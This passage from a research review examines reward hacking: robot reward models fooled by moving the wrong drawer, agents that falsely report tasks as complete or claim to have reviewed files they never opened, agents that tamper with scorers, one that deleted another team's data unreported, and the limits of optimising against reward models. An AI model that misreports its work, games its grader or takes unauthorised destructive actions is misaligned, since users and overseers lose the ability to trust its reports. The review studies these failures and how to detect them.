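| Physical robot, wrong-drawer failures after training | 24.2% | 10.8% | 10.0% |

In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had favoured the decoy, the re-rendered reward eliminated decoy stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%. As a control, the researchers re-rendered the frames without moving the objects back. Those three runs ended with 47 to 91 decoy stacks out of 128, so the improvement came from moving the objects back. In two of them, decoy stacks replaced real successes, which fell from 24 before training to one in each run.

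A cruder rule gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than a millimetre. In the drawer task, the starting policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes, so nearly all of them lost their reward, and training reduced the number of successes to 25.

Re-rendering needs no labels, but it does need a simulator that can restore and redraw every moment of an attempt. It can therefore be used when training happens in simulation, as it did here, but not when training directly on a real robot. In that case, a developer could train a small classifier on labelled outcomes instead. When Luo and colleagues used one as the reward for their second starting policy, success rose by 15.8 points and wrong-drawer failures didn't increase. The simulator supplied the 384 labels the classifier needed, but on a real robot a person would have had to supply them.

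Moving objects back also works only if the robot had no good reason to move them. If the instruction is to put corn in a pot and the robot has to take off the lid, the new frames would show the lid back on, and a success might look like a failure. A failure might also look like a success, since a robot that knocks over a glass on its way to the drawer would be rewarded for frames in which the glass is still standing. The repair removes the reward for moving the wrong object but adds no penalty. This may be why, with the re-rendered reward, the share of attempts that opened the upper drawer for any reason still rose by 4.7 points, about as much as in the control.

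### Harder examples of failure

A more general solution would be a reward model that can tell the drawers apart. Luo and colleagues recommend training it on hard negatives, wrong examples that closely resemble right ones. Here, these are videos of the robot performing the requested action on another object in the same scene. *Mastering Negation* (2026), a paper about finding objects in images from written descriptions, notes that hard negatives help test and improve a model's ability to distinguish similar things.

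Robometer and RoboReward both trained on examples of the wrong task, but many of these were probably too easy to recognize. When Robometer's training compared two different tasks, half of the pairs came from different collections of recordings, so the background alone could show which video was right. Liang and colleagues later tested Robometer on pairs of different tasks recorded in new settings. It picked the right video 97.6% of the time, but a model can score that high without being able to tell one drawer from the next.

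Lee and colleagues' invented instructions often change more than the object. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is paired with "clean the pot on the stove", which a model can reject just by detecting that nothing was cleaned. Their instructions for near misses, which should score 3 or 4, must keep the same target object. This may be why RoboReward-8B gave wrong-drawer failures the same average score as successes (0.95 when rescaled from 0 to 1), even though handling the wrong object should score only 1 before rescaling under its rules.

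Luo and colleagues didn't train a reward model on harder negatives, so it isn't known how much they would help. Lee and colleagues' results give some reason for optimism. When they left the invented failures out of RoboReward-4B's training, its average error on their benchmark rose from 0.85 points to 1.45, so the choice of negatives matters. Suitable videos shouldn't be hard to find, since the drawer robot opened the wrong drawer in about one attempt in seven before it had received any reward.

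## Agents that report unfinished work as done

A software agent usually writes its own account of what it did, and the user may see little else. An airline's customer-service agent might write that it has changed a booking and refunded $686 when the database shows neither. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this false success, meaning that the agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the system shows otherwise.

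### Claims and database records

Advani took most of the evidence from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. A program grades each attempt by comparing the final database with the correct one, so the agent's wording can't affect the result. Eight models had made 9,876 attempts, of which 1,730 failed. Advani searched the closing message of each failed attempt for phrases that assert completion, such as "all set", or admit failure, such as "I cannot". About 36% of these messages claimed success, 44% admitted failure and the rest were ambiguous. In a sample of 200, these labels matched a human reader's 91.5% of the time.

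False successes made up about 6% of all attempts. The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which reasons at length before it acts. In its false successes, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to reason that an action should have worked without checking whether it had.

On a second benchmark, AppWorld, agents write code to use simulated email, payment and shopping apps. Some finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so nobody has to interpret their wording. Of the 1,879 failed attempts that recorded one of these, 1,425 (75.8%) recorded "success".

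That figure covers only two of the four agent designs, running older models such as GPT-4o. The other two designs write "success" whenever they finish, whatever the result, so Advani left them out. The figure also excludes attempts that stopped without any signal. The 75.8% is good evidence that false success also occurs outside customer service, but it doesn't estimate how often agents in general misreport their work.

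In tau2-bench's telecoms tasks, only 3% of failures were false successes, compared with 45% in the airline tasks and 47% in the shop tasks. The simulated telecoms customer can check the system's state independently, which may expose a false claim before the conversation ends. However, the benchmark has only one domain of this kind, with 15 false successes, so another difference between the domains could explain the low rate.

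### Why model judges missed the failures

Developers often have a second language model read an agent's record and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tried five such judges with five prompts each, on a sample of tau2-bench attempts. None reached an AUROC of 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, where guessing gives 0.5. Giving the judges the full task specification, which the agents never had, didn't help.

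Confident language partly explains the judges' errors. Three judges scored completion from 0 to 1, and they scored attempts with confident closing messages 0.27 to 0.36 higher than attempts that admitted failure, regardless of the outcome. But removing the closing message raised the best judge's AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.64, so the judges must have had other difficulties too.

AppWorld agents write no closing message, so the judges there saw only the sequence of calls to the apps. Advani reports that the judges treated long, complicated sequences as a sign of completion, even if the agent had only read data and changed nothing. The test compared false successes with honest failures. Neither group completed the task, so a perfect judge of completion would rate them equally and score an AUROC of 0.5. The best AUROC of 0.54 therefore doesn't show that the judges failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores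 of 0.27 to 0.37 are better evidence of bias, because they mean it usually rated the false successes as more complete than the honest failures.

Advani also trained simple classifiers on word patterns, which reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on new tau2-bench tasks. Advani reports that reviewing the 10% of attempts a classifier ranks as most suspicious would catch 72% of false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the reported precision implies that nearly half of the attempts in the judge's test set were false successes. Even a perfect judge could have caught only about 22% of them by flagging a tenth of the set. The classifiers' advantage in AUROC doesn't have this problem, but it nearly disappeared when Advani trained them on airline conversations and tested them on retail ones, or the reverse.

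### Reviews of files that nobody opened

An agent can also misreport how it worked. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, count a response as overclaiming if it reports work that the agent's own record shows it didn't do. They gave twelve models five review tasks of 100 to 519 files each, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of mathematical proofs before sign-off. All the files fitted in each model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). The researchers asked each agent to report what its review had covered.

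The researchers counted a file as opened if at least one line unique to it had appeared in the agent's context. A language model then compared each report with the list of unopened files and classified whether the agent had admitted the gap, left it out or falsely claimed a complete review. The table covers some of the models tested.

| Model | Runs that left a file unopened | Of these, claimed a complete review | Of these, left out the gap |
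|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 58% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56% | 40% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% |
| All twelve models | 68% | 53% | 27% |

About 80% of the incomplete reviews were misleading in one of these two ways. The explicit claims are the stronger evidence, because neither a sensible decision to search a large collection selectively nor a careless omission from a short report would explain an agent's statement that it read files it never opened.

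These claims matter to users because they can hide missed defects. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32% for runs that opened every file. Runs that admitted the review was incomplete missed even more (77%), but their reports at least gave readers a warning.

In a further experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade subagents, which are extra copies that each take on part of the work. Requiring them reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, and the number of those that were misleading from 276 to 183. The misleading share of incomplete reviews rose from 81% to 94%, but this does not show that delegation made the agents less honest, because the reviews that stayed incomplete may have been those whose gaps were hardest to notice.

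Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the tasks demanding and developed them mainly by testing Claude Opus. Simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce overclaiming, so the rates apply to long, tedious reviews and probably overstate how often agents misreport shorter jobs.

### Correct results and broken procedures

Sometimes an agent leaves the database in the correct state but breaks rules along the way. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this corrupt success. They ran three models on the airline and retail tasks of tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, and counted a success only if it also passed six checks. The agent had to follow company policy, describe that policy correctly, report data accurately, have done what it said it did, respect the customer's wishes and answer the customer's questions.

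| Model, retail tasks | Success rate | Success rate with the six checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.61 | 0.27 |

GPT-5 checked the successes for violations. The researchers read all 131 airline successes it rejected and agreed with about 94% of its decisions. They searched the accepted successes less thoroughly, so GPT-5 may have missed violations there. On the other hand, a single minor slip disqualifies an attempt just as a serious one does.

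Only some of these violations involve false reports. In the airline tasks, about 65% of GPT-5's violations concerned company policy, and 19% were mismatches between its words and its actions. GPT-5 repeatedly promised to do something once the customer had agreed, then never made the tool call. The fall from 0.79 to 0.58 is therefore better evidence that success rates hide poor procedure than that agents lie about their work.

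More recent models differ greatly in how often they cheat, even when they come from the same company. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

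The tracker measures cheating in general, including tampering with the scorer, crossing boundaries, and meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted 9,100 MB that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A low score on this test is encouraging but doesn't establish that a model's reports are accurate. Smyth and colleagues tested earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the overclaiming rates they found may not apply to the newest ones.

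### Apparent-success-seeking and its possible causes

Smyth and colleagues set out to measure a pattern that Ryan Greenblatt had described in April 2026, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. In what Greenblatt calls apparent-success-seeking, an AI tries to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of other objectives, across many kinds of task. He mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult projects. The models often skipped the harder parts, then produced a long list of accomplishments, sometimes with check marks. These write-ups could fool other AIs that reviewed the work, occasionally even when the reviewers' instructions named the exact kind of cheating to look for.

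Greenblatt suspects the behaviour is a mixture of learned habits, caused mainly by training that graded hard-to-check tasks badly. He doesn't think the models are pursuing a coherent hidden goal. His account draws on his own experience with unusually demanding work, and he says it is often unclear whether a given failure reflects poor alignment or poor ability. He thought there was about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced on comparable tasks within a year.

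The claim that training rewarded the appearance of completion is an inference. Advani, Smyth and colleagues, and Greenblatt all observed models that were already trained, and none of them trained a model under different rewards. The claim is plausible, because training can make chat answers more persuasive without making them more accurate, and in a theoretical example, a software assistant learns to hide its errors when evaluators see only a log.

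An invented example shows what that claim predicts. Suppose an agent starts with 50% genuine success, 25% false success and 25% honest failure. One judge checks the system's state and gives a reward of 1 for genuine success and 0 otherwise. Another reads only the closing message, so it gives 1 for both genuine and false success. With b = 0.5, the reweighting rule produces these results:

| | Before training | Judge checks the state | Judge reads the message |
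|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine success | 50% | 88% | 64% |
| False success | 25% | 6% | 32% |
| Honest failure | 25% | 6% | 4% |
| False successes as a share of failures | 50% | 50% | 88% |

After training against the judge that reads the message, most of the remaining failures are false successes, much as Advani found on AppWorld. But an agent could also have had a high share of false successes before any reinforcement learning, and training against a perfect state check would have left that share high. A high share therefore doesn't show which kind of training the agent had unless the share was also measured before training.

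A rival explanation is that the agent is mistaken about what it did. An agent that has opened 200 of 240 files may lose track of the rest, or repeat a subagent's claim without checking it. Smyth and colleagues found something similar in the proof task. When they gave a model a single defective proof, it approved the proof in some runs after restating the faulty step correctly, as if it had recalled the standard argument instead of reading the one in the file. In those runs, the model also stated that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none.

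Greenblatt's experience suggests that error doesn't fully explain these false reports. When he asked a model whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically answered right away that it hadn't. So the model had this information, though it may not have used it when writing the report.

Agents may also have learned to write this way from human examples. People mostly write completion reports after finishing a task, so a model that imitates these reports would tend to describe the work as finished. Language models deferred to users' claims even before preference training, and they might similarly overclaim before anyone rewards them for it.

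Smyth and colleagues offer another possibility, goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. If the training tasks were short enough that agents always did the work they reported, the reward never distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. Since no grader was fooled in that case, a better grader would not help, and the remedy would be to train on longer tasks.

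They also suggest that agents have more incentive to overclaim when the real work takes more effort. Advani's AppWorld results don't fit this well, because false successes made up 88% of failures on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest.

The best evidence for the proposed cause comes from OpenAI, which, according to Smyth and colleagues, blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 94% of their incomplete reviews. The training may still have had an effect, because nobody has tested the same models without it, and because admitting that a task is impossible is different from admitting that one stopped early.

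An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would measure one model's overclaiming, then train two copies of it on the same file reviews for the same length of time. The judge would see only the final report for the first copy. For the second, it would also see a record of which files the copy opened, and would penalise false claims. If rewarding appearances causes overclaiming, overclaiming should rise in the first copy but not in the second. To test goal misgeneralisation, the researchers could train a third copy only on short reviews, with the full record available to the judge, and then test it on long ones.

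To test whether the false claims are simple mistakes, the researchers could give each trained agent a list of the files it has opened, right before it writes its report. If the false claims then disappeared, the agent had probably lost track of which files it had opened. The researchers should count misleading reports among all runs as well as among incomplete ones, because training also changes which reviews remain incomplete.

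### Judges that inspect the result

A judge that relies on the agent's account can reward work that the agent didn't do. Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *ProRe*, built a judge for agents that operate phone apps. If the task is to take two photos, for example, screenshots may not show whether the phone saved them. After the agent finishes, a language model sends a second agent to check the phone's gallery for two new photos. The language model then compares what the second agent found with what the first appeared to do.

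This works partly because checking a task is easier than doing it. On three benchmarks, the same agent completed 64% to 67% of the checking tasks but only 28% to 54% of the original ones. The judge's verdicts were right 93.7% of the time on average, and it was up to 5.3% more accurate than judges that only read the record.

Even so, a judge that is 93.7% accurate could reward many failures if successes are rare. Suppose it is equally accurate on successes and failures, and the agent succeeds in 20% of attempts. The judge correctly accepts 0.2 × 0.937 = 18.7% of all attempts and wrongly accepts 0.8 × 0.063 = 5.0%, so about a fifth of the accepted attempts are failures. Dai and colleagues used their judge to decide when an agent should try again, which raised success by up to 22.4%. They didn't test whether training agents on the judge's verdicts would make their reports more accurate.

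The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describes SmartSnap, which trains the agent to collect evidence of its own success so that the judge doesn't have to read a long record. But this lets the agent choose what the judge sees, so the judge would need some way to notice missing evidence. Hu and colleagues also caution that a system's state isn't enough to determine whether an agent met an ambiguous goal or respected safety limits. The state also doesn't show whether an agent read a file, so a check for overclaiming has to use the record of the agent's actions.

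The clearest test of inspecting the result is in *CogEvol* (2026), which describes a system that makes educational web pages, including simulations and games. Its developers first trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a reward based entirely on how the pages looked. The model produced games that had attractive opening screens but didn't work, and its score on games fell by 12.1 points. The developers then added a program that opens each page in a browser and operates the controls, and they gave zero reward to pages that failed badly. When they retrained from the same starting point on the same data, the games score rose by 5.8 points instead.

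The effect was larger in a 27-billion-parameter model. Its games score was 54.6 before this stage of training, 18.8 after training on appearance alone and 57.6 after training with the browser test. Scores from the judge that saw only screenshots had fallen by just 9.7 points. This is both staged success and neglect, because the games looked better than they were and were less playable than before this stage of training. The comparison has the control that the studies of agents' reports lack, but it concerns web pages, not what an agent writes about its work.

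The scores are biased towards the second reward because the benchmark includes the same browser test, but pages also improved on other checks. On a separate set of 127 topics, the number of pages that ran without errors rose from 116 to 123. People who tried pages by hand found 6 of 24 unusable before the change and 3 of 30 after it, though the two rounds were small and used somewhat different prompts.

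Human graders might not have prevented the problem if they had given partial credit for appearance. One person rated 128 of the pages for overall quality. The browser test had given 18 of those pages a zero because nothing happened when it used the controls, but the person gave 13 of the 18 some credit. The developers kept the score for unresponsive pages at zero, since even a little credit would reward the model for making more of them.

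## What happens as optimisation goes further

A developer who can't improve a reward can still choose how hard to optimise against it. In the kitchen example, when the reward slightly overrated staged success, training first raised the rate of genuine success and then lowered it. To find that turning point in a real system, a developer would have to measure true quality repeatedly during optimisation, which would take a huge number of human judgements.

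### A gold reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a large reward model in place of the people. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, scored pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer was always labelled as the preferred one. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and used the gold score as the measure of true quality. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) later tested ensembles in the same set-up.

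The experiments used two optimisation methods. One was best-of-n selection, which draws n answers from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The other was ordinary reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. With both methods, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold score typically rose and then fell.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing among 1,000 answers gives a KL of 5.9 and a d of 2.4. The gain in gold score closely followed these curves:

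- best-of-n: d(a − bd)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d)

Here a reflects how much the policy gains early on, and b reflects how fast the reward model's errors reduce that gain. This b is not the strength of the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying several and keeping the best. They chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right very near the start, where its slope is infinite.

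With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the slope of the best-of-n curve is 1 − 0.2d. The gold score therefore peaks at d = 5, with a gain of 2.5, then falls back to its starting value at d = 10 and below it after that. Reaching d = 5 by best-of-n would take about 200 billion answers per question, so a developer would never see this peak. With b = 0.2, the peak moves to d = 2.5, which takes only about 1,400 answers.

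The same b has a quite different effect in the reinforcement learning formula, where the curve peaks at ln d = a/b − 1. With a = 1, the peak is near d = 8,100 for b = 0.1. For b = 0.3, the curve peaks near d = 10 and returns to zero at d = 28. Reinforcement learning also uses much more KL than best-of-n for the same rise in proxy reward, so KL is a poor way to compare how hard two methods have optimised.

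### What moves the peak

Larger reward models had a smaller *b*. Under reinforcement learning, *a* hardly changed with reward model size, so a larger reward model mainly allowed the policy to be optimised further before its gold score fell. Training the reward model on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes. The larger policy gained less because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. The KL penalty worked like stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved from its starting point but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their training settings.

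Fresh comparisons should help more. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each one. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

k × (d/k) × (a − b ln(d/k)) = d(a − b ln d) + bd ln k.

With a = 1, b = 0.3 and d = 10, four rounds would raise the gain from 3.1 to 7.3. Gao and colleagues derived this formula but didn't test it. The formula fits the Atari results, where continued feedback removed exploits that a frozen reward model had allowed.

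Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons to see how the peak gold score depends on the number of comparisons, M. For their smallest reward model, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for ln M and 80.3% for √M. In their theoretical model, the best possible gain grows so slowly that doubling it means raising M to roughly its fourth power, for instance from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

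The theory also implies that the KL a policy can safely reach grows only with ln M. The rough reason is that a behaviour that turns up less than once in M answers is probably missing from the comparisons, so the reward model's score for it is a guess. Raising a behaviour's probability from 1/M to 1 takes a KL of ln M. Beyond about that KL, the policy can reach behaviours that no comparison covered. Aouad and colleagues checked how the peak grows with M by selecting and reweighting sampled answers, so it is not yet known how well the law holds when a policy is trained.

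### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the reward model can't fully explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy reward is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Half of any rise in the proxy reward is then a real improvement in quality, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy reward but never falls.

Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that the policy moves away from the answers the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the point where the extra length helps.

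Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting in *Lecture 9*. An overfitted policy does well only on the prompts it trained on, whereas an overoptimised one earns a high proxy reward on new prompts too, even though that reward doesn't fully measure the task.

### What a falling gold score detects

A falling gold score can reveal that a policy only looks successful, as long as the gold model doesn't also reward that appearance. For example, if a small reward model gives higher scores for padding and the gold model doesn't, the two scores diverge as the policy adds padding.

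Both scores rise, though, if the policy exploits an error that the two models share. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out cases where people choose what only appears to match their intent, and they cite the simulated hand that seemed to grasp a ball. A gold model given the same camera view would presumably have scored the hand highly too. Lambert describes a method from Anthropic that has the same weakness. It splits the human comparisons in half, trains a reward model on each half, optimises the policy against one and scores it with the other. This exposes errors specific to one reward model, but a mistake that most of the labellers make will be in both halves.

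Even a perfect gold score can fail to reveal staged success, because genuine success may increase at the same time. This happened in the kitchen example when the reward ranked the outcomes correctly, and with the robot that opened the wrong drawer.

The gold score can fall even when the policy's output would fool no one. Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare tokens because of quirks in the reward model, and no reader would mistake that for a good answer. The gap between proxy and gold scores is probably a better sign than the fall that a policy only looks successful, but noise also widens the gap, so someone still has to check what the policy is doing.

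### When a proxy leaves something out

The gold experiment doesn't show which parts of an answer got worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) offer a theory of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each. The attributes compete because raising any of them uses some of a limited shared capacity. The agent's proxy reward counts only some of these attributes.

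They prove in their first theorem that if optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed capacity to raise a rewarded attribute. That would increase the proxy reward, so the state would not be final.

Suppose a cleaning robot has 16 units of effort. Keeping the visible floor at cleanliness x takes 2^x units, and keeping the floor behind the counter at cleanliness y takes 2^y. The owner values x + y, but the reward is x alone. In the table, the robot uses all its spare effort before diverting any from the floor behind the counter.

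| Visible floor (x) | Behind the counter (y) | Effort used | True value (x + y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| 3.8 | 1 | 16 | 4.8 |
| 3.9 | 0 | 16 | 3.9 |
| 4.0 | −4 | 16 | 0.0 |
| 4.0 | −10 | 16 | −6.0 |

True value rises and then falls, as the gold score did. How far it falls depends on how dirty the hidden floor can get. If y can't go below 1, the robot neglects the hidden floor but still leaves its owner better off than at the start.

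The second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited harm, meaning that true value eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Formally, for every level of true value, the set of feasible states at least that good must be closed and bounded.

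A blind spot in the reward didn't by itself change the kitchen robot's ratio of genuine to staged success, because both outcomes scored the same. Here, the work the reward misses takes effort away from the work it scores, so attempts that skip the missed work score higher and training favours them. This competition may be why conciseness suffered so much in the medical rubric experiments, since it conflicts directly with adding material.

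Further optimisation need not lead to neglect if the hidden work doesn't compete with the visible work, or is a necessary step towards it. The same is true if the agent must leave the omitted attributes unchanged. For example, a robot that must keep y at 3 will raise x to 3 and stop at a true value of 6, the best possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that regular updates to the proxy can work. The person keeps rewarding whichever attributes currently offer the most value for the capacity they use, and stops the agent when none stands out. This guarantees improvement only if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. The theorems describe endless optimisation, but a developer can stop at the point shown in the second row of the table.

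In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) reach a milder result for agents that partly share the designer's aims. Suppose two qualities matter equally, each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, and the reward covers only one. If the reward and the designer's real aims influence the agent equally, the agent gives the unrewarded quality 20% of its effort instead of the ideal 50%.

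The conclusion that reward hacking is a structural equilibrium and "not a correctable bug" is stronger than the proof supports. The proof compares the agent with an ideal one, not with the same agent before training, and it holds total effort fixed. An agent can underinvest in a quality compared with the ideal and still improve at it if training increases the total effort it can spend. For example, if that total triples, 20% of the new total is more than 50% of the old one.

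Including every attribute in the reward may not be enough either. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that adding up several valid rewards with fixed weights can steer training towards whichever reward is easiest to raise.

### Small errors and large losses

A reward model needs to be accurate on the answers that the optimised policy will give, but developers usually measure its accuracy on answers from the starting policy. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) treats accuracy on the optimised policy's answers as a prediction problem in which a reweighting rule sets how much each answer counts.

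In the earlier toy example, the judge overrated rare bad outputs by 0.1, and optimising with a KL penalty of strength 0.02 raised their share from 1% to 60%. If the bad outputs start out ten thousand times rarer, at one in a million, the judge's average error is also ten thousand times smaller. But lowering the penalty to 0.007 still raises their share to about 60%, so this much smaller average error lets the penalty be reduced by less than a factor of three before bad outputs become as common as in the first case.

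More data of the same kind may not solve this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers a reward model that can't represent people's judgements exactly. With unlimited data, the reward model reaches its best fit to the starting policy's answers, but this is generally not the best fit to the answers the policy gives once it has changed. Training may therefore never reach the best policy.

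### Why benchmarks predict trained policies poorly

Benchmarks for reward models typically pair a good answer with a bad one and count how often the model scores the good one higher. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that this accuracy has only a weak positive correlation with the performance of trained policies. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, investigated why, using 14 public reward models and mathematics problems with known answers.

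They optimised against each reward model by best-of-n, fitted Gao and colleagues' curve to the proxy reward and to true quality, and defined

degree of overoptimisation = area between the two curves / area under the true curve.

If the proxy reward grows as d and true quality as d(1 − 0.1d), the degree of overoptimisation up to d = 5 is 4.17 / 8.33, or 0.5. This measure predicted well how policies did after reinforcement learning (r² above 0.7, where 1 is a perfect linear fit). But calculating it takes more than 500,000 model runs per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a benchmark that would predict it with less computation. The table shows five of the 16 benchmark designs they tried, with correctness as true quality and one of their two policies.

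| Correct answers | Wrong answers | r² with degree of overoptimisation |
|---|---|---|
| one, written by a person | one, from a GPT-4 without preference training | 0.03 |
| one, a person's solution rewritten by GPT-4o | three versions of one GPT-4o answer in different styles | 0.21 |
| same | one, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| same | nine, from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |
| three, from randomly chosen models | three, from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

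The mathematics section of RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, uses the design in the top row. Its human-written solutions averaged 219 tokens and its machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could often pick the right answer by its length or style. Easy cases similarly inflated Robometer's overall accuracy. The better designs remove such giveaways and include more kinds of mistake, which makes the test answers closer to what an optimised policy would produce.

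The study tested only 14 reward models, so small differences between benchmark designs mean little. One design had an r² close to 0.9 for overoptimisation but predicted the results of reinforcement learning less well (0.74) than another design did (over 0.83), so Kim and colleagues advise against choosing a benchmark solely on the overoptimisation measure. When they repeated the analysis with a strong reward model in place of the known answers, the designs ranked in nearly the same order. This is some reassurance about gold models, at least in mathematics, where the best ones are good.

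### Training that made answers worse

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that read both images and text. In the main task, the model had to answer harmless questions about an image and refuse risky ones. One reward was based only on the form of the response and strongly favoured refusals. Another also checked for keywords from a reference answer. A much larger model then rated responses from before and after reinforcement learning on a scale of 0 to 10, and flagged those it classified as reward hacking.

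| Model size and reward | Average change in quality | Responses flagged as reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, form only | −0.98 | 42.6% |
| 32 billion parameters, form only | −0.64 | 18.3% |
| 2 billion parameters, with keywords | +0.21 | 25.5% |
| 32 billion parameters, with keywords | +0.22 | 11.9% |

With the form-only reward, the proxy reward climbed while quality fell. The damage was smaller in a larger model, but the 32-billion-parameter model still gave a worse response than before in 54.9% of cases. Models that began from the same point improved on average with the keyword reward, so the form-only reward caused the decline. Even with the keyword reward, 26.4% of the larger model's responses got worse, though some of that may be noise in the ratings.

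Yao and colleagues argue that training created new failures rather than only preserving old ones. Their evidence is the newly rewarded failure rate, which is the share of reward hacking among responses whose proxy reward had gone up. In several set-ups, reward hacking was more common among these responses than among all responses. But the rate doesn't account for whether the model's earlier response to the same question was already reward hacking. The direct comparisons of quality before and after training are better evidence for their claim.

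The paper also describes a model that read a chart, gave the right answer and supported it with details that weren't in the chart. A possible remedy is to reward visual evidence. When a keyword search checked for that evidence, reward hacking on the image-safety task rose from 25.5% to 27.7%, since a model can mention an object without having found it in the image. On chart questions, where a model judge checked the evidence instead, the rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%.

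Yao and colleagues conclude that such rewards help only when the check is reliable. That is plausible, but they ran the two checks on different tasks, and they used the same model as the judge for the chart reward and as their evaluator. Evaluation by a different judge, or by a person looking at the charts, could show whether the trained model had become more faithful to the charts or only better at getting high scores from the original judge.

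## Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

A developer who doubts a single reward model can train several, called an ensemble, and combine their scores into one reward. If the models make different mistakes, a behaviour that one of them overrates should get lower scores from the others. The developer can also apply an uncertainty penalty, which reduces the combined reward when the models' scores differ. Neither step needs more human judgements, so ensembles are one of the cheaper responses to overoptimisation.

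### Three ways to combine the scores

The usual rules for turning several scores into one reward are:

- *Mean*: the average of the scores.
- *Minimum*, or worst-case optimisation: the lowest score.
- *Variance penalty*, or uncertainty-weighted optimisation: the mean minus λ times the variance. The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

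The table applies each rule to the kitchen robot, with λ = 1 and invented scores from five models whose only input is the photograph of the floor.

| Behaviour | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubbish in the bin | 0.65 from each | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Arm held over the camera | 1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Rubbish behind the counter | 0.70 from each | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

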